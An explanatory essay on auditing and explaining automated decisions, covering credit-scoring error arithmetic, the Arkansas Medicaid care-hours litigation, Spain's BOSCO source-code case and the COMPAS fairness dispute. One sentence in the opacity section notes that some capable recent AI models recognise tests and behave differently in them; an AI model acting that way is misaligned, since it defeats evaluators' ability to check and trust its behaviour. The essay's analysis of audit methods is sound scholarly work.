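# Transparency of Automated Decisions: Auditing Their Quality and Explaining Them to the People Affected

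## Two meanings of transparency

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that somebody uses to make one. Banks use these systems to approve or refuse loans, welfare offices to choose which claims to check for fraud, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and employers to sort job applications. The organisation that uses the system to make decisions is its operator, which has often bought the software from a separate vendor. The person the decision is about is the affected person, who usually has no technical or legal training.

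Calls for automated decision systems to be transparent include two different demands. The first is that someone competent be able to check how well a system works, including how often it errs, whether it errs more for some groups than for others, and whether its rules follow the law. This structured check against stated criteria is an audit. The second is that the affected person be able to find out how a particular result came about. The account they receive is an explanation. An audit covers hundreds or thousands of decisions at once and requires statistical and sometimes legal skill. Its findings go to a regulator, a court, the operator or the press. An explanation concerns one decision and goes to one person, so it must be understandable to a reader who doesn't know what an error rate is.

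Anyone who demands transparency should therefore specify what the operator must disclose and to whom, as de Laat (2017) argued in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*. De Laat starts from the position that operators should disclose everything to everyone, but abandons it because of four objections: public datasets leak private information, people who know the rules can game them, companies lose an edge over competitors, and most readers learn little from a sophisticated model even when it is public. De Laat instead supports full disclosure to oversight bodies alone, with a preference for models that people can interpret. An affected person would then know that somebody qualified had looked at the system. That knowledge is worth having, but it doesn't give them any information they could use to respond to their own refusal.

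### Three uses of an explanation

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates three purposes people have in asking for an explanation: justification, recourse and contesting.

Justification concerns whether anyone should use the system at all. It matters to everyone who might be subject to the system's decisions, and it depends largely on the system's track record, but also on whether the grounds for its decisions are legitimate. Nobody can reasonably expect a loan applicant to assess a track record, so Huang and Grote assign the task of producing the evidence to experts, who validate, audit and monitor the system. The public has a right to be told that this evidence exists and meets a proper standard. The developers and the operator bear the burden of proof.

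Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. For example, a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview can look for an internship. Such advice assumes that the decision was sound, and it has to name something the person can change, which rules out factors such as age.

Contesting means arguing that a past decision was wrong and that the operator should reverse it. The two sides are opponents, since the affected person has to find a mistake that the operator may well hope nobody finds. Huang and Grote require only that the person's information show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, which takes less evidence than overturning the decision. They also limit their account to fully automated decisions. When an official makes the final decision, the person must also find out how the official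 interpreted the score.

A one-sentence explanation can rarely serve both recourse and contesting. Someone planning to reapply needs to know about income or savings, while someone who suspects discrimination needs to know about race, age or sex, which they cannot change. This is a particular problem for counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change and have become the usual form of advice to rejected applicants.

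An explanation of one decision also does not justify the system that made it. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, point out that such an explanation takes the system's criteria for granted. An applicant who is told that their income was too low, for example, has to accept that income is a proper ground for judging people. Nor can one explanation show whether errors fall more heavily on one group, because that pattern appears only over many decisions. A single explanation can even mislead. If postcode acts as a proxy for race in a system that does not have race among its features (the items of information it uses about a person), no explanation will mention race. Conversely, an applicant may learn that race changed the outcome in a system whose designers included race to make its predictions fairer. Loi and colleagues propose that operators publish what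 the system is for, how the designers turned that purpose into something measurable, and how the system performed in tests. A refused applicant could use this material to question the lender's whole practice, but it is unlikely to help them get a single refusal reversed.

### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) traces the opacity of machine learning to secrecy, lack of technical knowledge and complexity. *Data over dialogue* (2025) defines secrecy as developers keeping some or all of the system's components, such as the training data, inside the organisation. Lack of technical knowledge means that the user cannot interpret the components even if they are disclosed. Complexity means that nobody, not even an expert, can explain the model's reasoning in terms that people can understand. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) gives a remedy for each source of opacity.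 Laws can force disclosure. Education, and independent experts who advise affected people, can make up for missing knowledge. The main remedy for complexity is to use a model that people can interpret, though it may be less accurate.

*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) classifies opacity differently, into "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, "standard" opacity, which comes from the method of processing, and "deep" opacity, which concerns what new methods or combination with more data may yet reveal from the data. The scheme has no separate category for the affected person's lack of training, although this is the main reason why an audit report cannot also serve as an explanation.

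Auditing removes secrecy only for the auditor, and only if the operator or the law allows access. Missing knowledge is hardly an issue, since auditors can be chosen for their expertise. The system remains complex, but the auditor can mostly work around this by counting a model's errors, even if nobody understands how the model works. An explanation for the affected person must above all make up for missing knowledge. It reveals one decision and leaves the rest of the system secret. It does not remove complexity either. The explanation "income too low" may summarise a calculation that weighed dozens of features, and the applicant cannot tell whether the summary is accurate.

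The right remedy for opacity depends on its cause. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, classes COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts consult in sentencing, as a case of secrecy. Anyone with statistical training could assess its reasoning if trade-secret protection did not prevent it, so compulsory disclosure would solve the problem. Rost does not expect disclosure to solve the problem for the most capable recent models. Some of them recognise a test and behave differently in it, and full access to their weights, the numbers they acquired in training, does not solve that.

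Even where secrecy is the problem, publishing the source code is a poor solution. *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence* (Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, 2023) distinguishes between the program that learns from data and the program that contains the resulting model and scores new cases. The code of the learning program usually omits the settings and quality measures that guided the training, and with some methods the same data in a different order produce a different model. Neither program is enough to understand the system's behaviour. In most cases nobody needs to read either, because a tester can submit made-up cases and examine the results. Hauer and colleagues therefore treat published information and the ability to test as separate things. For example, an operator may publish the claim that its system is 90% accurate, and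 an outsider can check that claim by running the system on cases whose outcomes are known.

### What an auditor can get hold of

Auditors often struggle to obtain enough good data, as *Access Denied* (2025) notes, and what they can establish depends on their level of access.

An auditor who has only outcome records can see past decisions, the features of the people concerned and sometimes what happened to them later. The auditor can use these records to compare refusal rates between groups, and error rates if later outcomes are included, but cannot test what the system would have decided for the same applicant at a different address.

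With black-box access, an auditor can query the system by submitting applications, real or invented, and reading the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an audit: querying yields evidence about the specific system in use, works the same way whatever is inside it, and is far easier to repeat than a test of human recruiters. Queries alone don't show whether the system's decisions are right; to check that, the auditor needs a set of past cases with known outcomes.

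The fullest access includes the model, its data and its documentation. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) divide it into white-box access, to the model's inner workings, and outside-the-box access, to the data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who has the model typically still lacks the training data, so it is useful to ask for both kinds of access.

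The value of extra access depends on what the auditor wants to know. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) consider an auditor who tests whether a credit system's approval rates for two groups differ by more than a permitted margin, and who stops as soon as there is enough evidence. In their tests, richer outputs, such as the score behind each decision, could substantially reduce the number of queries needed for some measures of fairness, but they helped little when a system was close to the permitted margin. The score-based test also measures the gap in average scores, which is slightly different from the gap in approval rates that the rule limits.

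Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and used a second program to estimate the gap between two groups in each model's average predictions. When the second program was large enough, extra queries reduced the error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, on a gap that can range from 0 to 1. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information an auditor needs to estimate it.

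The situation is different when the operator cheats. Goyal and colleagues also simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different case. An auditor who saw only decisions scored 0.50 at detecting this, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor who could also see the model's internals scored roughly 0.7 on average. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that holds only while the operator answers honestly. The simulated models had five inputs each, so these effects may differ in size in a bank's system.

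### A thousand loan applications

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender's system refuses 200, of whom 120 would have defaulted and 80 would have repaid. It approves the other 800, and 40 of them default.

| | Default | Repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Approved | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 120 + 760 = 880 people, an accuracy of 88%. A lender that approved everybody would be right about 840 of them, or 84%, so most of the system's accuracy comes from the fact that most people repay. A false positive is a person the system refuses as a risk who would have repaid. The false positive rate is the share of all good payers who are refused, which is 80 of 840, or 9.5%. Of the 200 refusals, 120 are right, or 60%. This last figure is the one that matters to a person who has been refused, because it means there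 is a 40% chance that the refusal is a mistake, even though the lender can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 88%.

The labels need care because the choice of which outcome to call "positive" is a convention. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of American mortgage applicants, treats default as the positive case when it checks how well trouble with other loans predicts mortgage default. Soon afterwards, it treats repayment as the positive case when it plots the performance of a credit score.

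An auditor who has all these figures still cannot tell which 80 people the system wrongly refused. The estimate of 80 might come from a trial in which the lender approves 50 of the 200 refused applicants, chosen at random, and 20 of them repay. The auditor infers that about 40% of the refusals, or about 80, were mistakes. The auditor can identify the 20 who repaid, and they have already had their loans, but has no way to pick out the other 60 or so from the 150 applicants the lender still refuses.

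An explanation does not identify the refused applicants who would have repaid, either. Suppose the lender gives all 200 the reason "income too low". This may be accurate every time, since it is what the system based its decision on, but applicants who would have defaulted receive the same reason as those who would have paid every instalment. Telling them apart requires a fact that the system lacked or had wrong, such as a mistyped salary, a new job or a debt already cleared.

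Researchers disagree about whether the 80 have a complaint at all. Loi and colleagues, drawing on John Rawls's idea of procedural justice, argue that if a system pursues a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree and the operator applies it consistently, all its decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. Huang and Grote leave room for someone to accept the system and still dispute its decision about them. Their example is Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model flags as at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has to show that he probably belongs to the other 5%. He can, but only if he connects facts about diet, anaemia and his own illness that many patients would never connect. Consistency is a weak answer to Yaojun,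 who brings a relevant fact that the model did not take into account, though it is a good answer to someone who merely objects to the chance of error. A hospital could hear such facts from every patient and remain just as consistent.

The table also contains figures that a real lender would not have. Banks do not observe whether the people they refuse would have repaid, a problem that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses as selective labels. The lender knows only that 40 of the 800 applicants it approved defaulted, not how many of the 200 it refused would have. If all 200 would have defaulted, the system's accuracy is 96% and its false positive rate is zero, but if all 200 would have repaid, the accuracy is 76% and the false positive rate is 20.8% (200 of 960).

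The gaps in real data are wider. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalyses the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. By the same arithmetic, the accuracy of the bank's decisions could have been anywhere between 39% and 98%. Statisticians can sometimes narrow such a gap to a single figure by using a characteristic that predicts repayment but did not itself influence the decision. Bücker examined the 13 characteristics the bank had used, and six more in the 2014 records of the American lender Lending Club, which funded 223,102 of 1,839,397 applications. None was suitable, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any characteristic that predicts it.

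Many evaluators leave out refused applicants, and the error can be large. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) compared several methods' estimates of a credit scorecard's performance with its actual performance on a sample representing all borrowers. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking, estimates that ignored refused applicants were typically off by 0.12. A Bayesian method that corrected for the missing applicants was off by 0.01.

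*How Costly is Noise?* used applicants' other debts to estimate the missing outcomes. More than 90% of the mortgage applicants in its sample had at least one other loan product, so the study could count a refused applicant as a bad risk if they fell 90 days or more behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. By this measure, the credit score separated good risks from bad 7% less well for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less well for the poorest quarter than for those with higher incomes. The measure is only a substitute for mortgage outcomes, because some people who fall behind on a credit card would have kept up their mortgage payments.

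## Checking benefit software against the law in Arkansas and Spain

Software that applies a legal rule to known facts is easier to check than software that predicts whether someone will repay a loan or reoffend. The law determines the right answer, so anyone with the rule and the claimant's file can work it out by hand and compare it with the decision, without waiting to see what the claimant does later. If the two differ, the program has a fault and the claimant has grounds to contest the decision.

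Arkansas used software to set disabled people's hours of home care, and Spain uses software to decide who gets a discount on electricity bills. Outsiders found errors in both systems, but only after getting information that the people affected did not have.

### How Arkansas computed hours of care

In Arkansas, Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for helpers to visit elderly and disabled people at home so that they don't have to move into a nursing home. State nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person received. They could award up to 48 hours a week under a scheme for the elderly and 56 under one for younger people, according to figures the charity Legal Aid of Arkansas gave the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

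The Arkansas Department of Human Services changed this in two stages, which it describes in *Court Ordered Information*. In 2013 it introduced a standard assessment called ArPath, at first only to decide whether an applicant qualified for care. In January 2016 it merged the two schemes into one, ARChoices, and began using the ArPath results to set the hours as well, by a method called Resource Utilization Groups.

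An assessor recorded the person's diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs. A formula then used these to place the person in one of a fixed set of groups, each with a limit on weekly hours. For most recipients, the limit was below 40 hours. The higher limits were for people who met special criteria, such as depending on a machine to breathe or receiving food through an intravenous tube. The assessor could no longer add hours for a need that the formula did not count, and because the limits went by group, a single answer or diagnosis could change a person's hours.

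Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, describes one recipient, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. Her hands have stiffened, and she needs help to get out of bed, go to the bathroom and wash. A Legal Aid lawyer who fought the cuts wrote in Common Dreams (2025) that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the scheme lost hours of care, with reductions of 20% to 50%. Some had to lie in their own waste, and some got bed sores because nobody was there to turn them.

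Arkansas defended the new method as more objective. Officials quoted in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* said that nurses' discretion had invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that a substantial percentage of recipients had gained hours. Recipients answered that there was no evidence of such favouritism, and that the state had been unable to produce data on changes in either direction. A list of each person's hours before and after January 2016, which the department was best placed to compile, would have shown how many people gained or lost hours. Without one, we have only the recipients' lawyer's word for the figure of 4,000 and the department's word for the gains.

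### What the Arkansas courts decided

Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, sued the department in federal court. The lawsuit let her lawyers at Legal Aid take depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath before the trial. A recipient who only writes to the department cannot do this. The lawsuit also brought in Brant Fries, who had invented the method and was best placed to check the software. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) recounts that he found the state's version faulty. The system turned out to have put Jacobs in too mild a category.

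Jacobs could hardly have discovered this herself. She could see that her hours no longer covered her needs, but a strict method might have given her that few hours even when applied correctly. To show that the number came from a mistake, someone had to know how many hours the method should have given a person in her condition.

She won in November 2016 on a narrower point, notice. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, Judge D. Price Marshall of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled that the department had not adequately told recipients how its way of setting hours had changed. He rejected her claim that the department lacked ascertainable standards, meaning rules definite enough for a recipient to find out what they require. Legal Aid announced that more than 7,000 people could rest easier, but the judgment describes the injunction as relief for Jacobs, and the department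 kept using the algorithm.

Seven other recipients therefore sued in a state court in January 2017, in the case *Ledgerwood*. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017) sets out their argument that a formula which fixes people's benefits is a rule, and that Arkansas law requires a department to put a new rule before the public first. This argument did not require them to prove that the formula was wrong. The seven said that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A cut of that size would reduce 40 hours a week to about 23. Judge Wendell Griffen stopped the cuts for these seven while the case went on, and the state's Supreme Court upheld his order in November 2017.

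In May 2018 Griffen ruled in their favour on the main question. He barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule, because it had not given the public notice that the law required. The department responded with an emergency rule, and a week after his decision Griffen held it in contempt of court (Davis, *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*). But a federal Medicaid official told the department by email that the federal government had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve one that relied on professional discretion, so the state could not simply go back to relying on its nurses' judgment (quoted in Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*).

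In April 2019 the state's Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because the emergency rule had not broken the express terms of Griffen's earlier order, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). After the department adopted a permanent replacement by the proper procedure, Griffen lifted his ban and the Supreme Court dismissed the department's remaining appeal as moot, according to Justia's summary.

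Checking whether the software followed the law in Arkansas involved several separate questions. Fries found that the program did not correctly carry out the method it was supposed to use. Griffen found that the department had not followed the rulemaking procedure when it adopted the method. Neither check settles whether a correctly programmed and properly adopted formula gives a person with cerebral palsy enough help to live at home, and a check against the law cannot settle this if the law itself consists of the formula.

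The replacement system was technically simpler, though it still used algorithms, and it found 30% of the people in the scheme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the campaigners who had fought the earlier system.

### BOSCO and the electricity discount

This difficulty is smaller in Spain, because the law sets out the rule separately from the software. A royal decree and a ministerial order, both of October 2017, define the "vulnerable consumers" who qualify for the *bono social*, a discount on the electricity bill. Applicants go to an electricity company, which checks their eligibility with BOSCO, a program belonging to the ministry responsible for energy. BOSCO looks up the applicant's income and circumstances in government databases, including those of the tax agency and the social security system, and returns a result. A refusal is wrong if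 it does not match the decree, whatever the program's designers intended.

Civio, a Spanish foundation that investigates public administration, noticed errors in these results and then asked for the code, as its *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022) recounts. In September 2018 it asked the ministry for the technical specification, the test results, the source code (the instructions that programmers write for the computer to carry out), and any other document that would show how BOSCO worked. Civio later gave the courts two examples of errors, which appear in the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025), the judgment that ended the case. BOSCO refused the discount to widows, and it asked large families for a form of consent that the law did not mention.

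The ministry did not reply. Civio complained to Spain's Transparency Council, which hears disputes about access to public information, and in February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the source code. Civio received two documents. One, the "functional analysis", described what the program does and how. The other listed the situations an applicant might be in and the result BOSCO should give for each.

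The judge who heard Civio's first appeal, in 2021, thought these documents were enough. He held that they showed how the system worked and whether it worked correctly, so the claim that it contained errors had no basis. When the databases lacked information, BOSCO reported that it could not calculate a result, and the applicant could then send in documents. The judge did not consider this a refusal, but that distinction helps only applicants who learn that something is missing. The Supreme Court later took into account that BOSCO's responses did not include reasons, according to Civio (2025). A program that applies fixed conditions could easily give a reason by naming the condition that the applicant failed.

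The judge's view of the documents is fairly reasonable. Hauer and colleagues argued that outsiders seldom need to read code if they can submit invented cases and examine the results. But that is hard to do with BOSCO, which looks people up in official databases that have no records of invented people. A specification describes what a program should do. Suppose the law counts a widow's pension as a pension and the specification says so, but the programmer leaves widows' pensions off a list. If no test case involves a widow, neither the specification nor the test cases will show the mistake. Only someone who reads the code, or a widow who knows the law well enough to doubt her refusal, will find it. Arkansas had a fault of roughly this kind, in which the software implemented a sound method incorrectly.

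Reading the source code would not reveal that the tax agency has recorded someone's income wrongly, or prove that the version being read is the one in use. To catch such errors, a refused applicant needs to know what data BOSCO used about them and which condition they failed, neither of which is in the code.

### The case against publishing the code

The ministry gave the Transparency Council several reasons for withholding the code. It argued that code is not "public information" because it is neither a document nor content. It also argued that release would endanger national security, public security and personal data, and would let anyone copy a program that belonged to the state. It said it had considered releasing part of the material and found this impossible.

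The case came to focus on security. An official in charge of the ministry's IT warned of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker finds before the system's defenders do. He said that an attacker who had the source code could take time to look for such a flaw and use it without being noticed. The attacker might then read or alter applicants' records, which include disabilities and whether a person has suffered gender-based violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. An expert from the National Cryptologic Centre added that releasing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe. Two courts accepted this evidence, the second in April 2024.

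Besides citing the risk of hacking, those courts argued that BOSCO was a tool within an administrative procedure and that only the final decision had to be lawful. A refused applicant can challenge that decision, first within the administration and then in court, where a judge can compare it with the decree. On this view nobody needs to see the code, because each mistake can be corrected individually.

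The Supreme Court overturned both rulings in September 2025 and held that Civio had a right to the source code. It answered the argument about individual appeals by pointing out that an error in the program can deny thousands of people something they are entitled to, while a clerk who misreads a form harms one applicant. The court called this a "multiplier effect". It noted that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs work properly. The argument for individual appeals also assumes that people will appeal, but someone who has received no reasons for a decision has little basis for thinking an appeal would succeed.

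The court acknowledged that publishing code can carry security risks, but objected that the lower courts had accepted the experts' warnings without weighing them against the public interest or asking how far they applied to BOSCO. The National Cryptologic Centre's warning applied to every program, so treating it as sufficient would let the state refuse any request for code. The court added that designers can generally foresee the risks and build stronger protection into the system, and that independent readers may find flaws which the administration can then repair. It cited Radar Covid, Spain's contact-tracing app during the pandemic, as an example. It also agreed with Civio that a program's rules are separate from the personal data it processes, so the rules can be released without the data.

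The court decided the matter on the burden of proof. Access is the starting point, and a government that wants to refuse it has to show a specific danger. The ruling does not show that publishing BOSCO's code is safe. The court described the security benefits as "equally hypothetical", and there was little evidence about this program on either side.

Civio had also offered a compromise that would have reduced the risk. It would accept only the part of the code that decides who qualifies, which an outsider needs to compare BOSCO with the decree. The first judge had refused to consider this because Civio raised it too late in the proceedings.

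The court found the intellectual property argument weaker, calling the harm a "mere risk" that the government had never explained. The state owned BOSCO, was not selling it, and had built it to serve the public, all of which weakened its claim to protection. This reasoning is less useful against private companies, and the trade secrets of credit-scoring firms have needed other legal approaches. It also leaves a gap for public bodies, since many buy their software from vendors.

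Civio had also argued that copyright did not protect BOSCO's code. Spanish copyright does not cover laws or official decisions, and Civio claimed that the code was in effect a law because its version of the decree was the one actually applied to each applicant. The first judge rejected this, holding that code is neither a legal norm nor an administrative act. Griffen had come close to the opposite view in Arkansas, where he treated the algorithm as something the department had to adopt as a rule before using it.

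The Tribunal Supremo held that transparency about automated decisions may sometimes require access to the source code, so that people can check whether a system follows the rules it is meant to apply. As Civio has said, the ruling applies to any program a public administration uses that affects citizens, but it does not automatically require the release of code. Other authorities can still argue that their own case is different.

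### After the judgment

Civio was still waiting for the source code at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year, which lists enforcing the judgment among its aims for 2026. In August 2026, Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the page where it publishes the documents from the case, included the functional analysis, the test cases and the judgment, but not the code. Its English-language news had not announced a delivery either. The code's absence is weak evidence that the ministry was still withholding it, since Civio could have received it without publishing it. But it does mean that Civio found the errors it has made public, those affecting widows and large families, without the code.

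Such delays are common in Spain. Civio's report counts 324 transparency rulings that the central government disobeyed between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 that regional and local bodies disobeyed. The Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for litigation on digital rights, has since given Civio €25,000 to document which authorities are not following the BOSCO ruling and what arguments they use, and to choose two or three cases to take to court. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) lists social security and the public employment services among the targets.

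### Lawyers, experts and other claimants

All of these challenges needed legal help as well as disclosure to get far. Civio's case took seven years and went through three levels of court, and a lawyer, Javier de la Cueva, argued it at the end. In Arkansas, Legal Aid asked for $151,560 in fees for the Jacobs case. Judge Marshall awarded half of that, plus $8,007.30 for the depositions, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. People who qualify for Medicaid could not pay such a bill to recover some hours of help with washing and dressing.

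Both cases also depended on expert evidence. Fries could say that the Arkansas software was faulty because he knew how the method should behave. In Spain, the experts supported the government, which hurt Civio's case. When Civio complained about the new security arguments, the court that ruled against it in 2024 replied that Civio could have offered its own technical evidence and had not refuted the ministry's. The Supreme Court demanded more of the government and ruled for Civio, but claimants cannot rely on courts to do this.

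People could see that there was a fault to look for because others had the same problem. A widow who is refused a benefit may think she filled in the form wrongly, but refusals of several widows suggest that the program mishandles widows. In Arkansas, the Legal Aid lawyer Kevin De Liban told state legislators that his organisation had received no complaints about hours of care before 2016 and had since heard from about 175 people. Legal Aid used these contacts for lawsuits and other work. Its handout *ARChoices*, headed "Fighting the 4,000 Cuts", gave recipients a telephone number, an account of how the assessment had changed, and figures on how much of the state's Medicaid money went to nursing homes.

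Three cases under the system that replaced the Arkansas algorithm test what claimants can do through the official appeal alone. Ginger Elder, Benjamin Taylor and Jacquelyn Dearmore lost their home care under the new system. All three appealed immediately and asked to keep their care while their appeals were pending. The department cut it anyway, and they went without for several months. The campaigners say they had warned the state more than 20 times that it had to let people appeal before a cut took effect. Elder sued in May 2019, and the other two joined in 2020. The state tried to have the case dismissed, lost, appealed and lost again. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports that the state settled in 2023 for $460,000, including $120,000 for each of the three.

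## The COMPAS risk score and the defendants who could not check it

A defendant whom software rates as likely to reoffend must respond to the rating at the hearing, long before anyone can know whether it was right. The defendant also has no rule to check it against, whereas a Spanish widow who doubts BOSCO's result can compare it with a royal decree.

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is the best-known software of this kind in American criminal justice. Northpointe, which now does business as Equivant, built it and treats the formula as a trade secret.

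### What COMPAS predicts

The main questionnaire has 137 questions. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections explained in 2016 that the answers come from official criminal records, an interview and a form that the defendant fills in. The software uses the answers to calculate risk scales, which predict what a person will do, and needs scales, which identify problems, such as drug use or unemployment, that a treatment programme might address.

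Each risk scale uses only some of the answers. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) lists five inputs for the violent reoffending scale: history of violence, history of noncompliance, problems with work and education, current age, and age at first arrest. The software adds these up into a raw score and ranks it against a comparison group on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Because the score is a rank, an 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe has published which variables enter each scale but not their weights, so a defendant can find out that age at first arrest matters, but not how much a first arrest at 15 instead of 20 changes the score.

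The scales can also give results that their labels do not suggest. Wisconsin's corrections department warned its staff that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

Officials have used the scores at almost every stage of a criminal case. Broward County in Florida used them to decide whom to release before trial, Wisconsin judges saw them at sentencing, and New York's parole board consulted them before releasing prisoners. The clearest evidence of use in 2026 comes from a jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which uses COMPAS to assign prisoners to custody levels within 72 hours of admission. There the software predicts misconduct inside the jail, and staff overrode its recommendation in about 4.8% of cases between 2021 and 2024. Severson writes that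 hundreds of American jurisdictions use COMPAS. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' undated *COMPAS* page describes a tool that informs decisions from arrest to discharge, but it is unclear how many judges still see the scores at sentencing.

### ProPublica's audit

In May 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS by Angwin, Larson and colleagues. The article did much to start research on fairness in algorithms, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The reporters had no access to the formula and could not test it with invented defendants. But they had outcome records, because Florida has strong open-records laws.

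ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The Broward County sheriff's office supplied the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and the reporters kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. A check of 400 matches found errors in 3.75%. For the main comparison, the reporters kept the 7,214 people they could follow for two years. They counted a new arrest in that time as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates, and treated a medium or high score as flagging a risk of reoffending.

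| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged with a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score. The gap in false positive rates remained when the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above as flags. The rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a ratio of about three to one.

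The audit also found that, overall, COMPAS ranked two randomly chosen defendants in the right order 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Northpointe had reported 68% in its own study and described 70% as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy. The violence score did worse with the people it flagged. Of those 1,986 people, police arrested 389 (20%) for a violent crime within two years.

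Northpointe answered in Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, which "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company argued that a flag was equally predictive for both races, so a judge could draw the same conclusion from it about a Black defendant as about a white one. CJI, the criminal-justice institute where Kristin Bechtel worked, reported that she, Anthony Flores and Chris Lowenkamp had reanalysed the same data and also found no predictive bias by race. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica admitted that four of 10,985 records had overlapping dates, which made no difference to the result. It agreed with the company that about 60% of flags were right in both groups, but replied that the wrong flags fell far more often on Black defendants.

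### Why both sets of figures can be true

Suppose two groups each have 3,000 defendants, and 50% of group A and 40% of group B will reoffend. In both groups, the score fails to flag 35% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of those it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Will not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Rightly flagged (65% of those who reoffend) | 975 | 780 |
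| All flags (right flags ÷ 0.6) | 1,625 | 1,300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 650 | 520 |
| False positive rate | 650 ÷ 1,500 = 43% | 520 ÷ 1,800 = 29% |

Group A contains more people who reoffend, so it has more right flags. Since two flags in five are wrong, it also has more wrong ones, and these fall on a smaller number of people who will not reoffend. The same steps give a general formula. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of the group that reoffends, PPV the share of flags that are right, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. Then:

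FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The last factor is the share of reoffenders who are flagged, the middle one is the number of wrong flags for each right flag, and the first converts the result into a share of those who do not reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is right. Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three conditions: that a given score mean the same risk in both groups, that the average score among reoffenders be equal across the groups, and likewise among non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or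 the prediction is perfect.

In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By the formula, if white defendants had kept their own base rate but had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27%. If Black defendants had kept their own base rate but had white defendants' values for the other two measures, their false positive rate would have been 38%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for 15 to 17 points of the 21-point gap in false positive rates, depending on the calculation.

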